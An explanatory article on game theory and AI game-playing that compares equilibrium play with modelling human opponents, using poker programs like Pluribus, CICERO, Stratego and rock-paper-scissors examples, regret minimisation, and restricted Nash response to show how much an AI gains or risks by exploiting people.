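# Equilibrium Play and Models of Human Opponents: Where an AI's Strategic Advantage over People Comes From

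## What is the difference between playing an equilibrium and modelling an opponent?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, such as chess, an auction or a wage negotiation. A computer program facing people in such a situation can take two broad approaches. It can play an equilibrium, which in some games means following a strategy that guarantees a minimum average result whatever the other side does. The program can work out this strategy from the rules alone. Or it can model the opponent by predicting what people will do and choosing the best response to that prediction. Researchers have built strong programs of both kinds, but the second kind needs much more information about people.

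The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry shows why prediction alone can lead to endless second-guessing. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is otherwise safe. Falling rocks kill one in ten of those who use the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. The safe bridge looks best, so the pursuer will expect the fugitive to use it. The fugitive should therefore risk the rocks, but the pursuer will expect that too, and so on. The fugitive can avoid this problem by choosing among the bridges at random, with a set probability for each. If the pursuer wants the fugitive dead and does not mind how, a fugitive who takes the safe bridge 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37% survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer waits, and so no longer needs to guess what the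 pursuer is thinking.

### Strategies, equilibria and the two-player guarantee

A strategy is a complete plan that gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player might meet. The fugitive's 30/33/37 split is a strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium.

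How much a player gains from playing an equilibrium depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. In a wage negotiation, for example, the employer and the candidate disagree about the salary, but both would lose if the talks collapsed.

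Two-player zero-sum games come with a guarantee, and the reasoning behind it is short. Write $u(x, y)$ for what the first player earns on average when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The second player then earns $-u(x, y)$. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by leaving $y^*$, so no other strategy makes $-u(x^*, y)$ larger than $-u(x^*, y^*)$. Reverse the signs and this becomes

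$$u(x^*, y) \;\ge\; u(x^*, y^*) = v \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The first player therefore earns at least $v$, the value of the game, against any opponent. For the fugitive, $v$ is the 60% chance of survival. In a balanced game, where the two seats are alike, $v$ is 0, because each player can secure the same amount and the two amounts must add up to zero. An equilibrium player in such a game does not lose in expectation, whoever the opponent is. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this result to a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann.

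The guarantee that an equilibrium player will not lose in expectation has two qualifications. First, Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that the rules must give neither side a built-in advantage, or else the players must alternate sides. Alternating works because if one seat is worth $v$, the other is worth $-v$, so the difference cancels over two games. Second, "in expectation" refers to the long-run average, so an equilibrium poker player can still lose a hand, or a whole evening of them.

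The derivation uses no facts about the opponent. The inequality holds for every strategy $y$, whether the opponent is a champion who has spent a year studying the program or a beginner who bets at random. If there are several equilibria, the player does not need to know which one the opponent has in mind. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium.

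An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player won't lose, and its winnings come from the opponent's mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small game. A program picks the branch where a sensible opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human opponent blunders and the program scores 7. The program did not have to foresee the blunder, because in a zero-sum game an opponent's mistakes can only raise the program's score.

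The reverse is true when both players share the same payoff. If the program chooses a branch worth 8 because it assumes its human partner will play sensibly, and the partner errs, both get 1. The program loses most of the payoff because it was wrong about the human, so an accurate expectation would have helped it.

Adding players weakens the guarantee too, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. With three players, one who deviates from the equilibrium may gain nothing and still hurt the second player to the benefit of the third, because equilibrium rules out only a gain for the player who deviates. If players each choose an equilibrium separately, their strategies are also no longer guaranteed to form an equilibrium together. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is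 an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

In mixed-motive games, conventions add to the difficulty. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it helps a player only if the others follow it too. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues give language as the clearest example, because a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

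Programs usually search for equilibria by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. The program starts with random moves and, over many games, shifts towards actions that would have done better against its earlier versions. Some self-play algorithms provably converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but self-play alone does not guarantee one. Brown and Sandholm observe that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but people then learned to beat them. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

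### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show the whole trade-off. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Own move | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
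|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The equilibrium player mixes the three rows equally and earns 0 per round on average. A player who has spotted the opponent's habit plays paper every time, which is the best response, and earns 0.25 per round, or 75 points over 300 rounds.

The success of the best response depends on the accuracy of the prediction behind it. If the opponent switches entirely to scissors, the player who always chooses paper loses 1 per round, four times what they had been gaining from the opponent's habit. Even an opponent who deliberately throws scissors in one round out of five, and keeps the old mix in the other four, eliminates the whole gain. The equilibrium player still averages 0, whatever the opponent changes to.

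Exploitability measures this exposure as the amount a best-responding opponent could win from a strategy, beyond what an equilibrium strategy would concede. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, the rock-lover's strategy 0.25, and "always paper" 1. A player who always plays paper to take advantage of the rock-lover is therefore far more exploitable than the rock-lover. Exploitability describes only the worst case, so it does not measure how much a strategy will win from the flawed opponents a player actually meets.

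Rock-paper-scissors is unusual because every move earns exactly 0 on average against the equal mix, so an opponent can't make a mistake and the equilibrium player can't come out ahead on average. Brown and Sandholm point out that in larger games even tying with an equilibrium player can be hard, and an opponent who chooses poor actions will lose on average. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a program that plays both chess and poker, calls equilibrium play a "perfect defence". In poker, this defence can be enough to win a good deal of money from people.

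### Four levels of knowledge about an opponent

A player may know nothing about an opponent, know that particular person well, or know something in between. Much of the confusion about what AI systems "know" about people comes from failing to distinguish these levels. Four are enough here, and rock-paper-scissors can illustrate each.

At the lowest level, the player knows nothing about the opponent beyond the rules of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy is then the natural choice, for the reasons above.

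A population model, learned from many people's data, predicts how people in general act in a situation. For example, people tend to favour rock on the first move of rock-paper-scissors, according to earlier studies cited in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026). A player who knows this can open with paper against a stranger. The prediction will be wrong about many individuals, but on average paper will win more often than it loses.

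In-encounter inference means updating the prediction for one person from what that person says and does in the current game or conversation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who notices that half of the opponent's moves are rock shifts towards paper. Evidence of this sort builds up slowly. Over 20 rounds, this opponent will play rock about 10 times, but someone choosing at random will play it 10 or more times with a probability of about 9%. The player therefore has to weigh the winnings lost by waiting for more evidence against the risk of reacting to a chance pattern.

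Wang and colleagues compared people and language models at modelling an opponent. In the human data, 411 participants played 300-round games against simple bots, most of which a player could beat consistently only by detecting the pattern in their moves. (A win earned 3 points and a loss took away 1, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged.) The strongest of the Google and OpenAI models they tested won more often than the people did. To find out why, the researchers searched automatically for short programs that reproduced each side's choices. The programs for the strongest language models kept more elaborate predictions of the opponent than the program for the humans. They caution that a program can predict behaviour well without matching the mechanism that produced it, but this doesn't affect the finding that the models won more often.

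An individual model is a prediction about one person, built from stored data on that person before the encounter begins. A player with records of a rival's last thousand rounds might know that the rival repeats a move after winning and changes it after losing, and could use that from the first round. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (2023) gives a research example, a method that estimates how deeply each participant in a laboratory experiment reasons about what others will do and tracks that estimate from week to week.

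A program can combine these levels by starting from a population model, correcting it as the conversation goes on, and also drawing on a file it has on the person. In-encounter inference uses observations from today's game, which become part of an individual model if the program keeps them for the next one.

In the research literature, "modelling the opponent" can mean any of the last three. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goal. The history may come from the current interaction or from earlier ones. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and now covers partners as well. We therefore can't tell from the claim that an AI system won by modelling its opponents whether it had any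 information about those particular people.

Some of the earliest opponent modelling served to compute equilibria. In fictitious play, a 1951 method that Albrecht and Stone describe, each player counts the other's past moves and treats their frequencies as the other's strategy. A program that runs this procedure against a copy of itself is modelling an opponent, but its counts contain no information about people.

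### Two programs and a question

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. It computed its core strategy by self-play, without human data. During the matches, it did not adapt to its opponents' habits and had no information about who they were.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented CICERO, which ranked in the top 10% of regular participants in an online league for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and private negotiation. CICERO predicted the other players' moves using the board, the conversation so far and a model trained on records of human games. It then planned its own move as a near-best response to those predictions.

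Pluribus gained its advantage with no model of people, while CICERO relied on a population model and in-encounter inference. The games differ as much as the programs do, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Six-player poker is outside the two-player guarantee, so the theorem cannot by itself explain why Pluribus won. The CICERO paper tentatively suggests in a note that self-play may have been enough in poker because players have few opportunities to cooperate. If that is right, the structure of the situation determines how much an AI must know about people to gain an advantage over them. That raises the question of which of the four levels it needs outside games, where it may be bargaining with someone or trying to change their mind.

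## How did Pluribus beat professionals without studying them?

Pluribus developed a strategy through self-play before the matches, then refined it with new calculations during each hand. The two-player guarantee does not cover six-player poker, so the evidence for this method is its results against professionals.

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Players bet in four rounds, and the dealer turns up three shared cards before the second and one more before each of the last two. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the best five-card hand. "No-limit" means players can bet all their chips. In the matches, everyone began each hand with $10,000 in chips, and two players had to make opening bets of $50 and $100, called the small blind and the big blind.

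### Shrinking the game

No-limit hold'em has too many decision points for a program to reason about each one separately, so Pluribus works with a smaller version of the game, a simplification called abstraction. One part of abstraction limits the bet sizes. The rules allow any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but betting $201 is hardly different from betting $200, so Pluribus considers between one and 14 raise sizes at any point. The other part groups similar situations. For example, a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight call for much the same play, so the program can treat them as one. In the supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) count 169 strategically different starting hands and about 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards by the last round. The initial self-play kept all 169 starting hands separate but sorted the combinations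 in each later round into 200 groups.

Pluribus had no data on human play, but the researchers brought some poker knowledge to this step. They picked the raise sizes by hand, after seeing which sizes earlier versions of the program had favoured, and they grouped the cards by features specific to poker.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus computed a strategy for this smaller game with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned, in total over all the rounds of practice so far, by always choosing that action in a given situation. "Counterfactual" refers to the actions the player did not take, and "Monte Carlo" means that the algorithm samples hands at random instead of working through every possible one.

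Six copies of the program begin by playing at random. In each iteration, the program picks one copy to update and simulates a hand. It then goes back over that copy's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned, which it can do because it has every copy's strategy. Finally, it adds the differences to the running totals and changes the copy's strategy to match. For an action $a$ in a given situation, the update on iteration $T$ is

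$$R_T(a) = R_{T-1}(a) + v_T(a) - v_T, \qquad \sigma_{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_T(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b), 0)}.$$

Here $v_T(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned, $v_T$ is the average under the current strategy, $R_T(a)$ is the total regret and $\sigma_{T+1}(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ next time. If no action has positive regret, the copy chooses evenly among them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the arithmetic. A program starts by choosing each move with equal probability, and its opponent plays rock. Paper would have earned 1, rock 0 and scissors −1. Only paper beats the equal mix's average of 0, so the program plays paper next. This time the opponent plays scissors, and paper loses 1. Rock would have done 2 better and scissors 1 better. The program adds these differences to those from the first round, which gives totals of 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so it will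 next play rock with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. In self-play the opponent learns in the same way, so each copy keeps adjusting to exploit the other's habits.

The random play of the first iterations stays in the totals and slows learning, so for the first 400 minutes Pluribus gave later iterations more weight. Weighting each of 1,000 iterations by its number in the sequence cuts the first one's share of the total from a thousandth to about one part in 500,000. After 200 minutes, the program also began to skip, in 95% of iterations, most actions with extremely negative regret. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made learning about three times faster and that their changes to the skipping roughly doubled the speed of learning.

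Brown and Sandholm call the result the blueprint strategy. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which they priced at about $144 of cloud computing.

### Why six players remove the guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, this procedure leads to an equilibrium. Suppose that after many hands neither copy could have earned more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ extra per hand by switching to any one fixed strategy. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the two copies' average strategies, and $\bar{u}$ what the first copy earned per hand. Then

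$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \ge \bar{u} - \varepsilon.$$

The result of $\bar{x}$ against $\bar{y}$ lies between these two limits, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the average strategies. As practice continues, regret per hand shrinks towards zero, and so does $\varepsilon$.

The argument works only if one number, $\bar{u}$, describes both players' results and each player faces a single opponent. In six-player poker, a copy faces five opponents whose strategies changed together during practice. Their joint play is not the same as that of five players who each independently follow their own average strategy. The method still ensures that, in the long run, a copy does as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same practice opponents. But that guarantee covers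 only the practice games, and Brown and Sandholm do not claim that Pluribus reached an equilibrium.

An equilibrium might not have helped anyway. In the Lemonade Stand Game, for example, three players try to stay far apart on a ring measured in degrees. Suppose the first works out the equilibrium 0, 120, 240 and stands at 0, the second works out 40, 160, 280 and stands at 160, and the third works out 80, 200, 320 and stands at 200. Each has followed a correct equilibrium, but because they chose different ones, the second and third players are only 40 degrees apart, while the first has 160 degrees of space on either side.

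Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals, rather than a particular theoretical solution. Calling Pluribus an equilibrium player is shorthand, because its methods find equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, but in six-player poker they produced a strategy that happened to be strong and may not be an equilibrium.

### Searching during the hand

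The blueprint is coarse, so Pluribus relies on it mainly in the first round of betting, where it is most detailed. In later rounds, and sometimes in the first when an opponent bets an unusual amount, Pluribus computes a finer strategy for its current situation. It does this by looking a limited distance ahead, a method Brown and Sandholm consider the most important advance behind six-player play.

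Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess. A chess program can look several moves ahead, estimate the value of each position it reaches and choose the best line. When information is hidden, a position has no fixed value. For example, rock-paper-scissors can be played in turns, with the first player choosing secretly before the second responds. A program playing first might look one move ahead and assume that the second player will choose each move equally often. It would then value all three of its own moves at 0 and could play rock every time, which loses once the second player notices and switches to paper.

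To avoid this trap, the search lets every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, choose among four strategies for play beyond the search's limit. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version that favours folding folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%. An unbalanced plan would lose to an opponent who switched to one of these alternatives, so the search tends to find a plan that holds up against all of them. The researchers made the four strategies from Pluribus's own play, without using any real player's habits.

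Pluribus must also avoid revealing its cards through its bets. It first calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, then takes the action for the hand it has. Suppose two players are left in the last round with $100 in the pot, and Pluribus bets $100. An opponent whose hand can beat only a bluff would risk $100 to win $200 by calling. If Pluribus never bluffs, this opponent can safely fold every time. If half the bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent $50 on average. If a third are bluffs, calling earns $\frac{1}{3}(200) - \frac{2}{3}(100) = 0$ on average, the same as folding.

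The search also needs an estimate of what the other players hold. Two cards from a 52-card deck make 1,326 possible hands, and Pluribus begins by treating all of them as equally likely. It then updates the probabilities after each player's bets, using Bayes' rule. The update depends on how often a player with a given hand would bet that way, and Pluribus takes that frequency from its own strategy, as if every opponent were a copy of itself. If that strategy raises nine times as often with a pair of aces as with some weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over the weak hand by nine.

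This could go wrong if people depart from the expected strategy. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that "unsafe search", as they call the approach, has no performance guarantee even with two players and can sometimes produce highly exploitable strategies. They use it because it usually does better in practice than the safe alternatives. To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents having already departed from the expected strategy.

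### Two matches of 10,000 hands

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. Thirteen professionals took part, each of whom had won more than $1 million playing poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. They had no time limit on decisions, but the researchers asked them to play four tables at once.

Brown and Sandholm measured results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game). Because poker involves so much luck, they applied a correction called AIVAT. It uses Pluribus's known strategy and the odds of the cards to remove some of the chance from the score, which cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, like playing nine times as many hands. After this correction, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25 mbb/game. That is $4.80 a hand when the big blind is $100.

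Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such opponents. But the estimate is uncertain, and the range within two standard errors runs from about zero to nearly 100. The p-value was 0.028, meaning that a program with no advantage would do at least this well less than 3% of the time. This test was one-tailed, so it counted only results in Pluribus's favour. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

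In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who have both won multiple titles, each played 5,000 hands. The copies could not collude because they did not adapt and had no information about who was in which seat. Across the 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 32 mbb/game with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014). Elias lost 40 mbb/game (p = 0.033). Ferguson lost 25 mbb/game with a standard error of 20, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). The experiment was meant to measure the two players together, and their combined result supports the finding from the first match.

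The professionals could study their opponents, but Pluribus could not. In the first experiment, each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track that player's habits, and the researchers did not try to hide which player was Pluribus.

### Where the winnings came from

Elias, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), said Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. He thought most people could not do this consistently. This explains why the professionals found Pluribus hard to read, but being hard to read isn't enough to win money.

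Pluribus wins money from its opponents' errors. In the earlier example, a $100 bet is a bluff one time in three. An opponent who calls with a hand too weak to beat even the bluffs loses $100 every time. One who folds a hand that beats the bluffs and half of the genuine bets gives up $100 on average. Pluribus profits from both mistakes without predicting either. Some other errors, such as calling too often with a hand that beats only bluffs, lose nothing against balanced play, and only a player who adapts can profit from them.

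With six players, one person's mistake can also benefit someone other than Pluribus, so only matches could show how much of the lost money Pluribus would collect.

Learning without human examples also led Pluribus to depart from some human habits. It made far more "donk bets" than professionals do. A donk bet opens a round of betting after the player ended the previous round with a call, and conventional wisdom treats it as an error. In other cases its strategy matched the professional view, such as that merely calling the big blind is usually a mistake. Pluribus tried this play early in training and gradually dropped it.

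Poker suits this method partly because the rules forbid players to cooperate and nobody has to negotiate in words, so Pluribus had no need to learn human conventions. Self-play from scratch fared much worse among people in Diplomacy, where cooperation and negotiation matter. Poker hands also tend to narrow quickly to two players (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Reasoning*), which brings much of the play closer to the two-player case that the theory covers. Players also hold little private information. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, say that Pluribus would not have been feasible without optimisations specific to poker.

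### Recent programs in other games of hidden information

Newer programs have overcome some of these limits, at least in two-player games. In Stratego, each player tries to capture the other's flag. Players secretly arrange their 40 pieces at the start, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the largest online Stratego platform, but the best humans remained stronger. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) then presented Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It learned from scratch by self-play for a few thousand dollars and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

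Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks in which to find a weakness, and the researchers told him in advance that the program would not adapt to him. Like Pluribus, Ataraxos estimates hidden information as though its opponent played the way it does. It guesses the opponent's pieces using a network trained on its own games. Sokota and colleagues added random disruption to that training so that the network would cope better with players, such as humans, who arrange and move their pieces differently.

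Fog of War chess hides any square to which a player's pieces cannot move. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. During each game, it approximates an equilibrium for a sample of the positions that might be on the board. It evaluates them with the ordinary chess engine Stockfish and did not learn by self-play. It samples positions evenly, even if a human would be more likely to reach some than others. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent's behaviour could improve this step.

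Strong play in some of these games does not seem to require a guarantee of equilibrium. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. The program trained only against its current self and was rewarded only for winning or losing. People had learned to beat earlier self-play programs in Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but this one spent two months on the public one-on-one ladder without further training and came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever, 189–67. Straka and colleagues have not yet trained it for the game's team and free-for-all modes.

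The evidence is weaker for games that keep more than two players involved. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how many of a given digit everyone holds. Unlike in hold'em, nobody drops out during the bidding. Dewey and colleagues trained a program called Solly by self-play for a reduced version with three digits per hand, and tested it against former Wall Street traders with decades of experience. Against two of them at once, Solly won 17 units per 100 hands with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.27). Dewey and colleagues describe its play as elite human level. However, a sample of 100 hands is too small to show that Solly is better than the traders or to rule out that it is somewhat worse.

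Solly's games against language models show how a third player can change the result. Solly won 9 units per 100 hands against one copy of OpenAI's o3 but lost 3 against two copies. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion, because both copies bid according to their actual digits and believed each other's bids, which gave each copy information it could use. One copy won 15 units per 100 hands and the other lost 12, so most of the winner's gain came from the other copy. Solly could not adjust to this because its strategy is fixed. The researchers think humans who adapted would easily beat these models in a multi-player game, because they would soon notice how much the bids reveal.

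## How much more can be won by modelling the opponent, and what does it risk?

Solly could not adjust when two language models revealed their digits, and Pluribus was designed to ignore its opponents' habits. A single poker bet shows how much a player gives up by keeping a fixed strategy and what they risk by adapting to an opponent.

### One bet

Two players are left in the last round, the pot is 1, and one of them may bet 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a worthless one. The other player, the caller, has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor always bets with the winning hand, so they only have to decide how often to bluff with the worthless one.

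Let $b$ be the share of worthless hands that the bettor bluffs with. Against a caller who always calls, the winning hand collects the pot and the extra bet, which makes 2, and a bluff loses 1. Against a caller who always folds, either hand collects the pot of 1. The bettor therefore earns, on average,

$$\text{always calls: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2) - \tfrac{1}{2}b = 1 - \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad \text{always folds: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}b = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

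| Worthless hands used as bluffs | Caller always calls | Caller always folds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Half (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The equilibrium bettor bluffs with half the worthless hands and earns 0.75 against both callers, and against anyone who sometimes calls and sometimes folds. A bettor who knows which caller they face earns 1.0, a third more than the equilibrium bettor, but one who guesses wrong earns 0.5, a third less.

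A player who always folds has an obvious weakness but loses nothing by it against the equilibrium bettor. To profit from the weakness, the bettor has to bluff more, and will then earn less than at equilibrium if the caller starts calling. The bettor can go part of the way, for example by bluffing with three-quarters of the worthless hands. This earns 0.875 if the caller folds and 0.625 if the caller calls, compared with 0.75 at equilibrium, so each extra 0.01 the bettor hopes to win puts another 0.01 at risk.

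*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves a similar limit for matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The paper measures how far a player's earnings fall short of a perfect best response, both when the player's prediction of the opponent is right and when it is as wrong as it can be. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 2. The equilibrium player falls short by 1 in both cases, while a player who trusts the prediction completely falls short by 0 when it is right and by 2 in the worst case.

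### Better bargains in larger games

Full poker offers a better trade-off between winnings and risk than this, because it has many decisions and some earn much more than others for the risk involved. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tried to find the best trade-off in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet.

They first measured the danger of a plain best response. They watched a poker program play, typically for five million hands, counted how often it took each action in each type of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. One such program, A60, was an earlier failed attempt to build a program that exploits others. The best response to A60 won very large sums from it but lost to every other program in the test, including weak ones.

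Their remedy, restricted Nash response, assumes that the model is right only some of the time. In each hand, with probability $p$, the opponent must play as the model predicts. Otherwise the opponent may play whatever hurts most. If $m$ is the model, the method looks for the strategy $x$ that maximises

$$p\,u(x, m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x, y).$$

At $p = 0$ the answer is an equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for values of $p$ in between, no other strategy that is equally or less exploitable can earn more against the model. In the single bet above, if the model predicts folding, the answer jumps from bluffing half the time to bluffing every time as $p$ passes one half. In full poker the change is more gradual.

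The table gives results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where the small bet is the fixed bet of the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750. For the restricted response, the researchers chose $p$ so that a worst-case opponent could win only about 100.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other seven programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |
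| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |

The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and its losses elsewhere were small. But because A60 is such a weak target, the limit on exploitability reduced the restricted response's winnings to just over a quarter of the best response's. Against S1399, a stronger target, the limit made little difference, with the restricted response winning 112 and the best response 118.

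Even a small error in the model can also matter. S1399 is very similar to S1239, which the same method produced with a different amount of computation. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. With restricted responses the gap shrank to 6 (105 against 111), because they rely on weaknesses that the two programs share.

### How little a few hundred hands reveal

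No person will play five million hands, which would take more than 16 years at the pace of Pluribus's first match (10,000 hands in 12 days).

Results over a few hundred hands of poker are mostly luck. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, put the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at about 6 bets, and a strong player can hope to win about 0.05 bets per hand. After 300 hands, the average result per hand still has a standard error of about 0.35 bets, seven times the strong player's edge. Telling apart two players whose average winnings differ by 0.01 bets per hand can take more than a million hands.

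Watching individual decisions helps, but there are far too many kinds of decision to see each one often. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) gives a count of $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ distinguishable situations in two-player limit hold'em, and each hand visits only a handful. Even a crude question about one of them is hard to answer. Suppose the bet in the first example comes up in three hands out of 100, and the caller calls 60% of the time. After 300 hands, the bettor has seen about nine decisions. There is about a 27% chance that most of those nine were folds, which would lead the bettor to bluff more when bluffing less is correct. A correct reading of the caller gains only 0.05 per bet over equilibrium play, and a wrong reading loses the same amount.

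Real players also hide much of the evidence, because someone who folds doesn't show their cards. Johanson and Bowling's program had an easier task, since the data it learned from included both players' cards in every game.

Even so, restricted Nash response did badly on limited data. Johanson and Bowling tested it against a version of Orange, a program designed to be slightly too aggressive. A perfect counter-strategy could win at most 28 per game from this opponent. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, putting more trust in the model made the counter-strategy easier to exploit and less profitable against Orange itself. It ended up worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the data.

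The reason was that a single $p$ applies the same confidence everywhere. The model may be accurate for the opening bets, which the program has seen thousands of times, and pure guesswork for a rare situation on the last card. Data-biased response gives each situation its own probability, according to how often the program has seen the opponent act there. In one version,

$$p(s) = p_{\max} \times \min\!\left(\frac{n_s}{10},\, 1\right),$$

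where $n_s$ is the number of observations in situation $s$ and $p_{\max}$ is the most trust the designer will allow. If $p_{\max}$ is 0.9, four observations give a probability of 0.36. Where there are no observations, the probability is 0 and the program prepares for the worst, as an equilibrium player would.

Johanson and Bowling tested this method with between 100 and a million observed games and found it useful at every size. With 100 or 1,000 games it gained very little over equilibrium play, but it also added very little risk as long as $p_{\max}$ stayed below 1.

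The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. A million games of Orange against itself were no use to restricted Nash response, because Orange avoids many situations and the games contained no examples of how it would play in them. The researchers got a usable model by pairing Orange with a program that never folds and calls or raises at random, which forced Orange into situations it normally avoids. Data-biased response could make some use of the self-play games, though less than of the games against the random program. An AI that learns about people only by watching their ordinary behaviour may have the same gaps in its model of them.

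These problems explain why Brown and Sandholm did not let Pluribus adapt. They wrote that existing methods of exploiting opponents need too many samples to compete with human ability outside small games. They also pointed out that, with restricted exceptions, a program that departs from equilibrium play to exploit someone becomes exploitable itself.

### Gambling only with what the opponent has given away

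The exceptions come from work on safe exploitation. An earlier algorithm, described in *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), plays an approximate equilibrium for a set number of rounds while gathering observations, then switches to a best response. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* recommends first checking whether the opponent departs from equilibrium at all, and staying with equilibrium play if no clear weakness appears. But this check does not protect a player against an opponent who fakes a weakness and then drops it.

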